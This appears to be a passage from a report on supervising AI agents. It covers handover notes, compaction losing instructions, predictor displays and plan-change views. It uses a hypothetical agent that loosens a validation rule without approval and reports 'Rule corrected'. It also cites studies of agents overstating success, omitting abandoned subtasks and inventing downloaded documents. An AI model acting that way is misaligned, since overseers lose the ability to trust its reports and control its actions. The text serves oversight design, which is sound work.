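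The trial cannot show how much the contingency plans or the read-back contributed. Each hospital introduced them together, along with the rest of the format, a two-hour workshop, role-play, a computer module, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a poster campaign. Comparing the hospitals doesn't separate the effects either, because both practices became significantly more common at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. Separating them would require a trial that randomly assigned wards to versions of the format with and without each part.

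A later study gives another reason not to judge a handover by how complete the note is. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine quality elements were still better 18 months after the I-PASS programme began, but with no significant change in readmissions. Readmissions depend on much besides handovers, so this is only weak evidence against I-PASS.

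### How summaries of summaries lose events

Nobody hands over the overnight copy in person, so a language model might write the handover note from the log. If the log is too long for the model to read at once, the software has to summarise it in stages. *Engineering LLM Powered Multi-agent Framework for Autonomous CloudOps* (2025) describes a system that does this when users ask what has changed in their cloud services over the past month. It splits the data into chunks, summarises each chunk, and then summarises the summaries. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) describes a three-stage version for long dialogues, in which the model summarises each segment, merges the summaries in groups, and then merges the results into a final summary with a strict length limit.

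Losses accumulate across stages. If each stage keeps an event with probability 0.9, the event survives three stages with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. The supervisor of the overnight copy needs two events, the rise in skipping and the change of rule. If they survive independently, the chance that both reach the final summary is only about 0.53. In practice, a dull event may be dropped sooner than a striking one. The change of rule is at risk of being dropped because the agent logged it as a correction.

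Some software keeps a single running summary and rewrites it as new entries arrive, so the oldest events go through the most rewrites. If rewrites happen hourly from midnight to 07:00 and each has a 0.9 probability of keeping a given event, an event from before midnight goes through eight rewrites and has a probability of about 0.43 of remaining in the summary. The 03:30 rule change goes through four, so its probability is about 0.66.

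The 0.9 figure is close to what Liu (2026) measured in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, which used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played each game in turn, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. When a note correctly stated a fact about the rules, the next note also stated it correctly 89% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 87% of the time with GPT-6 Astra.

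These chains learned less than a single agent that played all eight times and kept its whole history. Liu then let each writer see the full record of earlier play as well as the previous note. The notes did not get longer, but on the ten games where each model had lost the most, access to the record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Asking the writer to keep a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas made little difference.

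Liu attributes the loss to writers leaving out observations whose importance they can't yet see. At 03:00, a modest rise in skipping might not seem worth including in the summary. Half an hour later, the agent changes the rule because of that rise, but a model working from the 03:00 summary can't connect the two. The games are artificial and the readers were agents, so the size of the loss may be different for people reading about real work. It is still sensible to keep the log and write each new summary from it. If the log is too long for that, the software can pass the detected events unchanged through every stage.

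Merging information can also introduce false statements. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured mistakes at each stage of several systems that research a question and write a report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the mistake rate was 3.8% for extracts from single documents and 62.0% for summaries that combined all the documents found for a query. Summarizing a night's log differs from summarizing a set of documents, but it also involves combining many separate pieces.

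### When an agent forgets its instructions

Agents also summarise for their own use. When a run nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the software replaces the earlier material with a summary, a step called compaction. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), this removes 90 to 99% of the text, and what remains may differ from one run to the next.

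Summaries can lose the user's instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced a test of whether constraints on how to do a task survive compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints on this test, whereas extracting the constraints separately preserved most of them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a smaller loss in long programming tasks, where the first summary dropped about one of the three rules against cheating and later summaries dropped more.

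Suppose the supervisor had told the copying agent not to change the validation rule without approval, and a compaction at 01:00 dropped that instruction. At 03:30 the agent would have no reason to ask for approval, and in the morning it would not know that it had broken an instruction and should report it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide, therefore recommends restoring the person's words and any measured facts verbatim after each summary. A handover note should likewise quote the supervisor's instructions and both rules verbatim.

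### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent usually ends a run with a report on what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with the records of the work. They found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support in 162 reports (37%), and three or more such claims in 57. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

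The researchers also studied 339 unfaithful claims that were discovered because a user objected and the agent admitted the problem. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes after making real edits and passing tests. One agent pushed a software fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check described the previous version, and the new one had not started. Another agent reported "All clean" after reducing a code checker's output to a line with only the totals, 236 files checked and no fixes applied. That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

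Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all claiming completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a supervisor with limited time should check claims of success first.

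Omissions are harder to measure, because the researcher first has to establish what the report should have contained. One agent in *AgentSWE* left out four setbacks it had recorded itself. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a user asked an agent to add and remove items in Spotify. The agent made the additions, abandoned the removals, marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Checking the reported additions would not reveal that the removals were missing. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage such omissions.

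A summariser that relies on the agent's messages will repeat their omissions. In 41 of the 68 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that contained evidence against the error, an agent received such evidence but never mentioned it. The summariser therefore also needs the tool outputs. These can still mislead if they contain material that the agent produced itself. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to obtain a document, invented one, saved it under the requested filename and then analysed it as if they had downloaded it.

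An agent can depart from its instructions and still report honestly. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies false reports of completion, counts a run as faithful if the agent used a different source or method and clearly disclosed the change. By that standard, "I loosened the rule because records were failing" would be an honest account of the overnight copy, but "Rule corrected" would not.

### Two notes for the overnight copy

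There is some evidence that handover notes save work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through tasks and had other agents take over. Providing a note along with the files cut the median number of steps by 20 to 46% compared with the files alone, depending on the model and the type of note. Providing the full trace cut it by 57 to 59%, but made the starting prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 with a note. Few supervisors could read that much in their remaining hour. Notes significantly raised the success rate for only one of the three models that took over. Notes with fixed fields for changes, test results, uncertainties and risks did not consistently beat free-form notes, so the fields are best treated as a checklist for the writer.

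This is a poor note for the supervisor who arrives at 07:00:

> The copy ran well overnight and is 92% complete. Skipped records rose temporarily, and the agent resolved this by correcting the validation rule. All checks are passing and the skip rate is back to normal. The copy should finish soon. No action is needed.

For the better note, suppose the database holds a million records and the copy began at 23:00. The times in brackets link to log entries.

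> The 08:00 deletion of the old database should wait until someone has inspected the records that fail the old validation rule. Between 02:10 and 03:30, the number of records failing validation rose from about 4 to 9 per thousand. At 03:30:12 the agent loosened the rule without a person's approval (the log entry includes the old and new text). The agent then skipped only 4 per thousand, but a separate check at 07:00 shows that 9 per thousand still fail the old rule. The new database therefore holds about 2,000 records that the old rule would have rejected. In the 03:30:12 entry, the agent says it considered setting the failing records aside, which is still possible, and stopping to ask, which it rejected because of the delay. The log shows no attempt at either. Nobody has inspected the failing records. They may be damaged, or the old rule may have been too strict. The log does not show whether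 a backup exists. At its average pace, the copy will finish at about 07:42, but if it has not passed 96% by 07:30, it will probably miss 08:00. If you cannot suspend the deletion, the failing records should be saved from the old database before 08:00.

The better note opens with the decision because the supervisor has only an hour. The poor note opens with reassurance, omits the deletion that makes action urgent, and ends with "no action is needed".

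The poor note also describes the rise in skipping as temporary. Skipping did fall, but the problem remained, since records kept failing the old rule at the same rate. The better note gives both rates, which shows that only the rule changed. The estimate of 2,000 is the number of records to inspect. The agent copied about 400,000 records in the three and a half hours after the change, and about five in every thousand would have failed the old rule but passed the new one.

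The words "resolved" and "correcting" repeat the agent's verdict on its own work. The better note describes the action and records that nobody approved it. It also reports that the agent "says it considered" two options, so a supervisor knows that nobody has confirmed this.

The poor note doesn't mention anything unresolved. The better one lists two possible explanations and leaves the question open, which gives the supervisor a reason to look at the records. It also states that it is unknown whether a backup exists, so the supervisor won't assume there is one.

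Finally, a finishing time gives the supervisor something to check, unlike "should finish soon", and the 96% mark gives a warning while there is still time to act. The last sentence gives the supervisor a contingency plan in case the main request fails. A colleague handing over in person could also ask for a read-back to check that the supervisor understood that "all checks passing" now refers to a weaker rule.

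### Linking each sentence to the log

Links make a note quicker to check, because the supervisor can open the entry for 03:30 and compare the two rules without searching through thousands of lines. Sentences without links are also easy to spot as claims that need support from elsewhere.

However, a genuine log entry may not support the sentence that cites it. The claim that the live service was healthy could have linked to a real health check of the wrong version. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim name the version it concerns, the conditions of the test and what remains unchecked. The entry may also be wrong. If "the agent corrected the rule" linked to the agent's message saying so, the link would confirm only that the agent had written the message. Links also don't help readers who don't open them, and some of the screenshots in the Magentic-UI studies went unopened.

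A program can do some of this checking before the supervisor arrives. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the trace. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%. The researchers annotated the claims themselves and acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They have not tested whether its warnings improve supervisors' decisions.

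Links and a detector of this kind cannot reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link to open and no claim to check. To find omissions, a program has to start from the log rather than the note. It could show the supervisor every detected event that no sentence in the note links to. This would have revealed that the poor note left out the 08:00 deletion, provided that the deletion had been detected. An omitted event that no detector found would still go unnoticed.

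## Predictor displays: showing where a process is heading

The better handover note predicted that the copy would finish at about 07:42 if it kept to its average pace. A predictor display continuously updates forecasts like this. It can use the same data as the cumulative-sum detector, but it shows where a change is leading, possibly before any alarm goes off.

*Effects of Historical and Predictive Information on Ability of Transport Pilot* (Trujillo, 1994) describes a flight on which such a warning might have helped. Missing seals caused the engines of Eastern Airlines flight 855 to leak oil. After one engine failed and the crew shut it down, the oil in the other two fell for 15 to 20 minutes before their low-oil alerts came on, too late to avoid a near-catastrophic failure. The falling level was visible throughout, but a standard gauge doesn't show when a value will reach its limit.

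### How a predictor computes a path

A predictor starts from the current state of the process, such as the amount of oil left. It combines this with a model, which is a rule for how that state changes, and an assumption about future inputs, meaning whatever people or the automation will do to the process in the meantime. It then computes a path that ends at the horizon, the furthest moment the display covers. For the leaking engine, the model might be that oil drains at the present rate, and the assumption might be that nobody shuts the engine down. If someone does, the path will be wrong even though the model was right.

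The simplest models extend the recent past. If x is the current value and v is the rate at which it is changing, first-order extrapolation gives the value after h hours as

x + vh

Second-order extrapolation adds a, the rate at which v itself is changing:

x + vh + ½ah²

The half is there because the rate rises gradually, so the average increase over the period is half the final one.

Suppose an agent has spent 600 dollars of a 1,000-dollar cap and is spending 100 dollars an hour. At a constant rate, it will use the remaining 400 dollars in 4 hours. If the rate rises steadily by 20 dollars an hour each hour, the agent will reach the cap after h hours, where 100h + 10h² = 400. This gives h = √65 − 5, or about 3.1 hours.

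| Hours from now | Total spent, constant rate | Total spent, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | $710 |
| 2 | $800 | $840 |
| 3 | $900 | $990 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,160 |

The two forecasts differ by only 10 dollars after an hour, but a supervisor who plans to check again in three and a half hours will be in time if the first is right and too late if the second is.

### Aircraft and remote driving

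In *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, Wickens and Morphew (1997) had 15 flight instructors fly a desktop simulator while keeping clear of one other aircraft. Each pilot flew 60 scenarios lasting a minute or two. In nine out of ten scenarios, the other aircraft would come within 3 miles horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically unless the pilot manoeuvred. The basic display drew a line from the pilot's own aircraft to its expected position 45 seconds later. A second display also drew this line for the other aircraft, and a third added a vector showing the direction and timing of the two aircraft's closest approach.

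Each addition reduced the number of predicted conflicts, in which the aircraft would come too close if both kept to their current courses. Actual conflicts also became rarer, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Pilots found the task less mentally demanding with the extra predictions, but the predictions did not free them to look elsewhere. With every display, they took about 4.1 seconds to notice faint targets at the top of the screen, which stood in for the view out of the window.

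Counting predicted conflicts favors the richest display, because that display showed them directly and pilots had been instructed to avoid them. The other aircraft also never changed course or speed, so the line drawn for it was always accurate.

Even a perfect prediction may not help if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In Trujillo's experiment, 18 airline pilots watched a dial for 5 or 10 seconds and then estimated how long the value would take to reach an alert range, which was between 20 and 80 seconds. One dial had a marker showing the value 5 seconds ahead, which was always exact. Another marked the value 5 seconds earlier, and a third had no marker. The pilots preferred the predictive dial, but their estimates were off by about 20 seconds with it, compared with 21 for the historical dial and 18 for the plain one. The error depended much more on how the value moved, averaging about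 13 seconds when it changed at a constant rate and 26 when it sped up and then slowed down.

The marker covered 5 seconds of a path that was up to 80 seconds long, so the pilots still had to do nearly all of the extrapolation. A better design would have computed the time to the alert, since the pilots had to estimate it. For the same reason, a spending display should show when the agent will reach the cap rather than forecast the next five minutes' spending.

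Predictors also add little where people already manage well. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, people drove a simulated car remotely with a delay of 150 milliseconds. They crashed three times with a predictive display and three times without, and the display did not measurably improve completion times or workload. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* even found that predictive components tended to increase the workload of people supervising several robots, though this may have been chance.

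### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetists especially need prediction because they can't directly see what they are trying to control. A drug injected into a vein takes effect elsewhere in the body, where its concentration is hard to measure during an operation. Software can estimate that concentration with a pharmacokinetic model, which divides the body into compartments and calculates step by step how the drug moves between them. A pharmacodynamic model then converts the concentration into an expected effect, such as the depth of sedation. Running both models forward predicts how the effect of the doses already given will build up and wear off.

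In Syroid, Agutter and colleagues' *Development and evaluation of a anesthesia drug display* (2002), 15 anaesthesiologists treated simulated patients with and without a display of these estimates. With the display, they kept the estimated concentrations of a sedative and a painkiller steadier and closer to the level that works for 95% of patients. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. But the patients' heart rate and blood pressure did not differ significantly. The display improved control of the quantities it showed, as might be expected when people can see them.

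A redesigned version did affect the simulated patients. It plotted drug levels from 30 minutes in the past to 10 minutes ahead, so it was both a history display and a predictor. In Albert, Drews and colleagues' *Evaluation of a Graphical Anesthesia Drug Display for Space Travel*, 31 clinicians gave anaesthesia in a realistic simulator, about half of them with the display. Seventeen minutes into a minor shoulder operation, the surgeon said a more invasive procedure was necessary, so the clinicians had to change their plans for a patient who already had several drugs in their body.

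| Measure | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain score in the second procedure (0 to 10) | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Average heart rate in the second procedure | 65 | 57 |
| Average arterial pressure in the second procedure | 90 | 80 |
| Time from closing the skin to the patient's eyes opening | 12.3 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| Total time | 47 minutes | 54 minutes |

The higher heart rate and blood pressure were improvements because they were closer to the patient's normal values. The faster waking fits the display's purpose, since a clinician who can see how slowly a drug will wear off can stop giving it earlier.

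However, the researchers had calibrated the simulator so that the patient's heart and circulation responded as the display's drug model predicted. Real patients vary, so these results show what a predictor can do when its model is correct. MedPath's *Evaluation of Drug Display in Critical Care Setting* describes a University of Utah trial designed to address this by validating the models on real patients before showing the display to anaesthesiologists. *The right picture is worth a thousand numbers*, a review of graphical displays in anaesthesia, gives the lack of conclusive clinical evidence as one reason for their delayed adoption.

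### Process control

In many process plants, the automation makes its own predictions. A model predictive controller, for example, adjusts several valves and other settings together. Elnawawi (2020), in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control*, explains that at each step the controller uses a model of the plant to plan future adjustments and predict the resulting readings up to a set horizon. The plant seldom responds exactly as predicted, so the controller measures the real response and recalculates the plan at the next step. A predictor display usually has to guess future inputs, but here the controller has already planned them. The plan is provisional, though, and an operator who treats it as a commitment will be surprised when it changes.

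Operators have still found these controllers hard to supervise. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed the work of operators whose displays were tables of numbers spread over several pages, and concluded that these tables did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control. *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides that cites their paper, shows one such page from a refinery. A temperature of 579.3, a predicted value of 579.36, a future value of 579.38, a steady-state value of 581.36 and an upper limit of 600 are scattered among about two dozen other entries.

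So the forecast was already on the screen, but an operator had to find the right numbers, work out that the temperature would settle about 19 degrees below its limit, and then do the same for 20 to 30 other variables. The redesign in the slides shows each variable's state and limits as a small graphic, plots trends and the history of the controller's optimisation, and has a "what-if" function for trying out changes. A plot can also show the controller's past and planned moves on one time axis, so an operator can see that the controller is about to open a valve further and consider whether that makes sense. Guerlain and colleagues' work is a design case study, so it is better evidence of what operators lacked than of how much a new display improves their performance.

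In *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, Smallman and Cook (2013) applied lessons from process plants to the supervision of unmanned military vehicles. They visited a refinery and a chemical plant, and interviewed 27 military specialists in unmanned systems. In both fields, people mostly reacted to alarms after a problem had appeared, and those who tried to anticipate problems had to work around their displays. Some drone operators circled important values on the screen and wrote the starting values beside them for comparison. Nuclear operators in earlier research had printed out whole screens for much the same purpose.

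For process plants, Smallman and Cook designed the Trendicon, a small symbol that shows whether a value is above or below normal, which way it is moving, whether it is getting worse and whether it has reached an alarm level. They also designed a board for a future supervisor of many vehicles, with one row per mission. In their example, a communication mission is becoming less resilient, and a mark beside its status shows that the computer predicts the decline will become critical. The same row shows bad weather, a possible cause.

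The paper reports no test of either design, and it describes one drawback, which is that people who watch a few chosen indicators may be slower to notice a problem that shows up elsewhere. For example, someone supervising the overnight copy with a trend board for speed, cost and skip rate would have seen three healthy trends at 07:00.

### Drawing uncertainty

A single predicted line looks more certain than it is. In the spending example, suppose the average rate from now on could be between 80 and 130 dollars an hour. After one hour the total would be between 680 and 730 dollars, and after three hours between 840 and 990. The agent could reach the cap in 3.1 to 5 hours.

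The usual way to show a forecast's uncertainty is a band that widens with time. It is compact, and a supervisor can see where its upper edge meets the spending cap. But people tend to treat the edges as firm limits, even though a band that covers 80% of possible outcomes leaves out one in five. They may also misunderstand the widening. The cone on a hurricane map widens because the storm's position becomes less certain, but in experiments many people have thought it meant that the storm itself would grow. A supervisor might similarly take a widening band of spending to mean that the agent will spend faster.

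A band also hides the shape of the possible paths. Suppose the agent will make one 200-dollar purchase at an unknown time in the next three hours. Every possible path contains a sudden jump, but the band only gets wider. Drawing a sample of perhaps 20 simulated paths would show the jumps, but people read too much into individual lines. In experiments that show several possible hurricane tracks, people tend to judge a place directly under one of the lines to be in more danger than a place just beside it, even though the choice of lines was partly chance. Someone looking at spending paths could make the same mistake by planning around the time when one line jumps.

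A quantile dotplot suits a supervisor who only needs to know when something will happen. The software divides the forecast into equally likely parts and draws a dot for each. Here is an invented forecast of when the agent will reach its cap, with 20 dots that each stand for a 5% chance:

```
2.5 to 3.0 hours    o
3.0 to 3.5 hours    o o o o o
3.5 to 4.0 hours    o o o o o o o
4.0 to 4.5 hours    o o o o
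4.5 to 5.0 hours    o o
5.0 to 5.5 hours    o
```

A supervisor who will be away for three and a half hours can count six dots before that time, which means a 30% chance of returning too late. In experiments with bus arrival times, people estimated probabilities slightly more consistently from dots than from a smooth curve. People can still misread a dotplot by looking only at the longest row and concluding that the answer is "between 3.5 and 4 hours". A dotplot also can't replace a plot of spending over time, because it doesn't show the path. Most of this evidence comes from members of the public reading weather and bus forecasts, and trained supervisors may make different mistakes.

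None of these methods shows uncertainty about the predictive model itself. If the software assumes that spending will stay between 80 and 130 dollars an hour and the agent starts 50 copies of itself, the true total will leave the predicted band almost immediately.

### How predictors mislead

Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, tested a predictor that was occasionally wrong. Pilots flew a simulator with a traffic display much like the one in the 1997 experiment. The errors harmed their performance somewhat, particularly when the faulty forecast showed a complicated conflict. The researchers took this as a sign that pilots were giving much of their attention to the predicted path, at the expense of the aircraft's actual position. However, the pilots knew how unreliable the predictor was and divided their attention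 between the two fairly sensibly.

Supervisors of AI agents seldom know how accurate a display's forecasts are, but the display could show them by keeping old forecasts on the screen. If the forecast three hours ago was that the agent would have spent $900 by now, and it has spent $990, the supervisor can see that the forecast was $90 too low. The actual values should also stay easy to see, because the supervisor needs them to notice when a forecast is wrong.

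Any fault in the model causes a larger error at a longer horizon. In the spending example, a first-order forecast ignores the rising rate, so it is too low by 10h² dollars, which is 10 dollars after one hour, 160 after four and 640 after eight. The second-order formula is also prone to error at long horizons, because the software has to estimate a from differences between rates that are themselves estimates. One expensive hour can look like a lasting acceleration, and the resulting error grows with the square of the horizon. A sensible rule is to end the line at the horizon beyond which past forecasts were too inaccurate for the decision. If the supervisor's decision lies beyond that point, it is better to schedule another check than to draw a longer line.

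Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If the predictor shows an agent reaching its cap at noon and a supervisor restricts the agent's tools, the agent won't reach the cap then. Anyone who later assesses the predictor needs a record of the intervention, or they will count the forecast as a false alarm.

### What can be extrapolated in an AI system

Spending is the easiest case because it is a running total that normally only goes up, the system can measure it exactly, and it usually has a known limit. The rate of spending may rise during a run because an agent often sends the growing record of its work to the model with each request. The rate may drop suddenly when the software compacts that record, so a forecast that spans a compaction will be poor.

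To predict the length of an approval queue, a display needs the rate at which agents submit actions and the rate at which the supervisor reviews them. Suppose 15 actions are waiting, the agents submit 30 more an hour and the supervisor can review 20. The queue grows by 10 an hour and will hold 35 actions in two hours. An action submitted then would wait an hour and three quarters. This forecast is useful because it shows the supervisor's own workload, which a list of the agents' current steps does not. But agents that are waiting for approval may stop submitting new requests, in which case the queue levels off and a forecast that assumes steady growth will be too high.

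Error rates are harder to extrapolate because they can't go below zero or above 100%, and they depend on what the agent is working on. In the overnight copy, extending the 02:10–02:50 rise in skipping to 07:00 would have predicted about 40 skipped records per thousand, but the rate levelled off at 9. Once the agent had loosened the rule, a predictor would have drawn a flat, reassuring line, so a predictor needs the same tamper-proof measurement as the cumulative-sum detector.

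An agent's choices can't be extrapolated in this way. A spending total moves through every value between 600 and 1,000 dollars, and its recent rate helps predict its next value. There is nothing halfway between setting a batch aside and loosening the rule that rejected it, so there is no rate to extrapolate. A small difference in the input, such as the wording of an error message, may lead to a different choice, and each choice changes what the agent will face next. Records of similar runs might show that agents edit a validation rule in, say, 3% of them. That could help a supervisor decide which runs to watch, but it wouldn't show whether a particular agent was about to do it.

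At 03:00, the skip rate, the cost and the pace of copying gave no sign of the edit the agent would make half an hour later. The only early sign would have been in the agent's plan, if the agent had written the edit there before making it.

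## Showing what an AI agent plans to do next

Many agent interfaces show the agent's plan, which might have given the supervisor of the overnight copy an early sign of the 03:30 rule change. A plan is one of three things a display can show about an agent's next actions.

| What the display offers | Example at 03:00 | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan: what the agent says it will do | "Copy and validate the remaining records, then write the report" | The agent does something else |
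| Stated expectation: what the agent says will result | "Skipping will return to normal after this batch" | The agent has misjudged the data |
| Independent forecast: an estimate of the agent's behaviour from another source | "Agents edited the validation rule in 3% of similar runs" | This run differs from the earlier ones |

Designers should label an agent's intentions and forecasts separately, because a supervisor who sees "next: write the report" may read an intention as a forecast. A forecast is useful even when it is wrong. If the agent expects a metric to fall by 03:00 and it does not, the display can mark the mismatch as an event.

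### The transparency model

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a widely used framework for such displays, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. It uses Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to organize what a person needs to know about an agent. The first level covers the agent's goals, status and planned actions. The second covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. The third covers what the agent predicts will happen. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems lists this third level's contents as projected future states, predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty about these.

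The third level is still the agent's own account. An agent that misunderstands its situation can give consistent but wrong information at all three levels.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and a backup, and the participant chose between them. Everyone used three displays: one showed the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added projected outcomes and uncertainty. Participants completed eight missions with each display, and the agent was wrong in three of the eight because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent.

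Participants made better choices with the fuller displays, trusted the agent more, and found it easier to use. They did not take longer or report a higher workload. This is encouraging, since extra panels had slowed people down in the frigate experiments. But participants in this experiment had one main decision to make per mission, and the added information was directly relevant to it.

The fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Later results on uncertainty are mixed. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty information did not raise trust further, and that transparency can bring benefits without adding workload. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar interface, people seemed to find the display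 less usable once it showed uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. Showing uncertainty may therefore be worthwhile even if people rate the display as less usable.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of two interfaces, one for soldiers working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of robotic vehicles. Teams performed better as transparency increased, and people's trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. These studies come from closely related projects, so they are weaker confirmation than studies by separate groups would be. They also mostly test whether a person can choose well between plans or judge an agent's advice. The supervisor of a language-model agent must also consider whether the agent will carry out the approved plan.

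### Approving a plan before the work begins

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could correct actions as the agent proposed them, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

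Three of the agent's original plans were flawed and three were correct. Results from the group that could not change anything show most clearly how people judge a plan by reading it. The trust figures for flawed plans in the table below are calculated from the published rates of justified distrust.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
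| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the correct ones 87% of the time, so reading a plan barely helped them tell whether it was flawed.

The currency plan put both exchanges into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left out one exchange. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but a plan that mentions both exchanges still looks complete.

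The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was correct, but when the agent had to choose an itinerary, it usually picked one that did not match the request. Nobody could have found that error by reading the plan. In their measure of well-calibrated trust, He and colleagues still count people who trusted this plan as right, because the measure compares trust with the plan's quality, not the result. For the same reason, they count people who trusted the credit-card plan as wrong, although the agent completed that task correctly in 78% of cases.

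Letting people edit the plans lowered average plan quality. The currency plan improved slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.35 on a five-point scale, but people made all three correct plans worse. Letting people correct actions during the run raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23% among those who could not edit the plan, but it did not help consistently across the other tasks. Taking part in either stage increased some kinds of mental load but did not change people's general trust in the agent.

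GPT-3.5-turbo is much less capable than current models, and the participants were online workers doing everyday tasks for someone else. A supervisor who knows the task well might judge plans better. But newer agents write more polished plans, and a polished plan with one bad step could be harder to reject.

### Preventing problems and catching them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. The 48 participants worked in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how people delegated work to the agent and how closely they stayed engaged, and some were based on a plan.

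Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But having a plan did not help people nearly as much to intervene successfully once such an action was visible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in trust, and those differences depended on the context.

An invented example shows why exposure, intervention and correction need separate counts. Suppose that in 100 runs without a plan view, agents take 40 problematic actions. Supervisors intervene in half of them and correct 60% of those, so 12 are corrected and 28 remain. In 100 runs with a plan view, agents take 20 problematic actions. Supervisors intervene and correct at the same rates, so 6 are corrected and 14 remain. The number of uncorrected actions has halved, although supervisors are no better at catching them. Someone who counted only the uncorrected actions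 might think the display had made supervisors more alert, and then rely on that alertness to catch problems the plan view did not prevent.

The participants' comments help explain the difference. Whether they intervened depended on their controls and on whether they could recognise when a risky moment called for their judgment. A plan can help by marking such moments in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview of the plan before consequential work begins and a separate confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. In the overnight copy, the preview would have shown a sound plan at 23:00. A confirmation before any edit to the validation rule would have asked someone to decide at 03:30, if someone was available to answer.

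### Showing how a plan has changed

A plan may change many times during a long run. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Others said that whenever they asked for a fix, they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed several places at once. A display can reduce this work by showing only the differences between two versions, as programmers do with code. If the copying agent revised its plan just before it edited the rule, the display might show this:

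```
Last approved plan: version 1, 22:55
Current plan: version 2, 03:29, not approved

    Connect to both databases
    Copy the records and validate each one
+   Correct the validation rule
    Write the final report
```

The plus sign marks the new step.

As with the event detector, the display should compare each new plan with the last version a person approved. If it compares each plan only with the previous one, small revisions can add up to a large change that it never shows. For example, "validate each record" might become "validate a large sample" and then "validate a sample if time allows". Each revision seems modest, but together they take the agent from checking every record to possibly checking none.

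Comparing only the wording of plans can also flag trivial changes and miss important ones. Language models often rewrite a whole plan when they revise it, so every line may look new although nothing important has changed. Giving each step a permanent identifier and having the agent edit steps individually avoids much of this. Missed changes are harder to prevent. If the agent weakens the validation rule without editing its plan, the step "validate each one" looks the same but means something different. The display therefore has to compare the rule, the permissions and any other settings the plan depends on, as well as the plan's text.

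A difference view shows what changed but not why. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it can be impossible in practice to establish why an agent changed its plan. The agent can give a reason, which the display should present as the agent's claim. Linking the revision to the log entries just before it gives the supervisor firmer evidence to check. In this example, those entries would show more than an hour of failing records.

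### How often agents depart from their plans

Plan views help people predict what agents will do only to the extent that agents follow their plans. Two large studies from 2026 suggest that the developers who relied on an agent's plan when reviewing its work were taking a risk.

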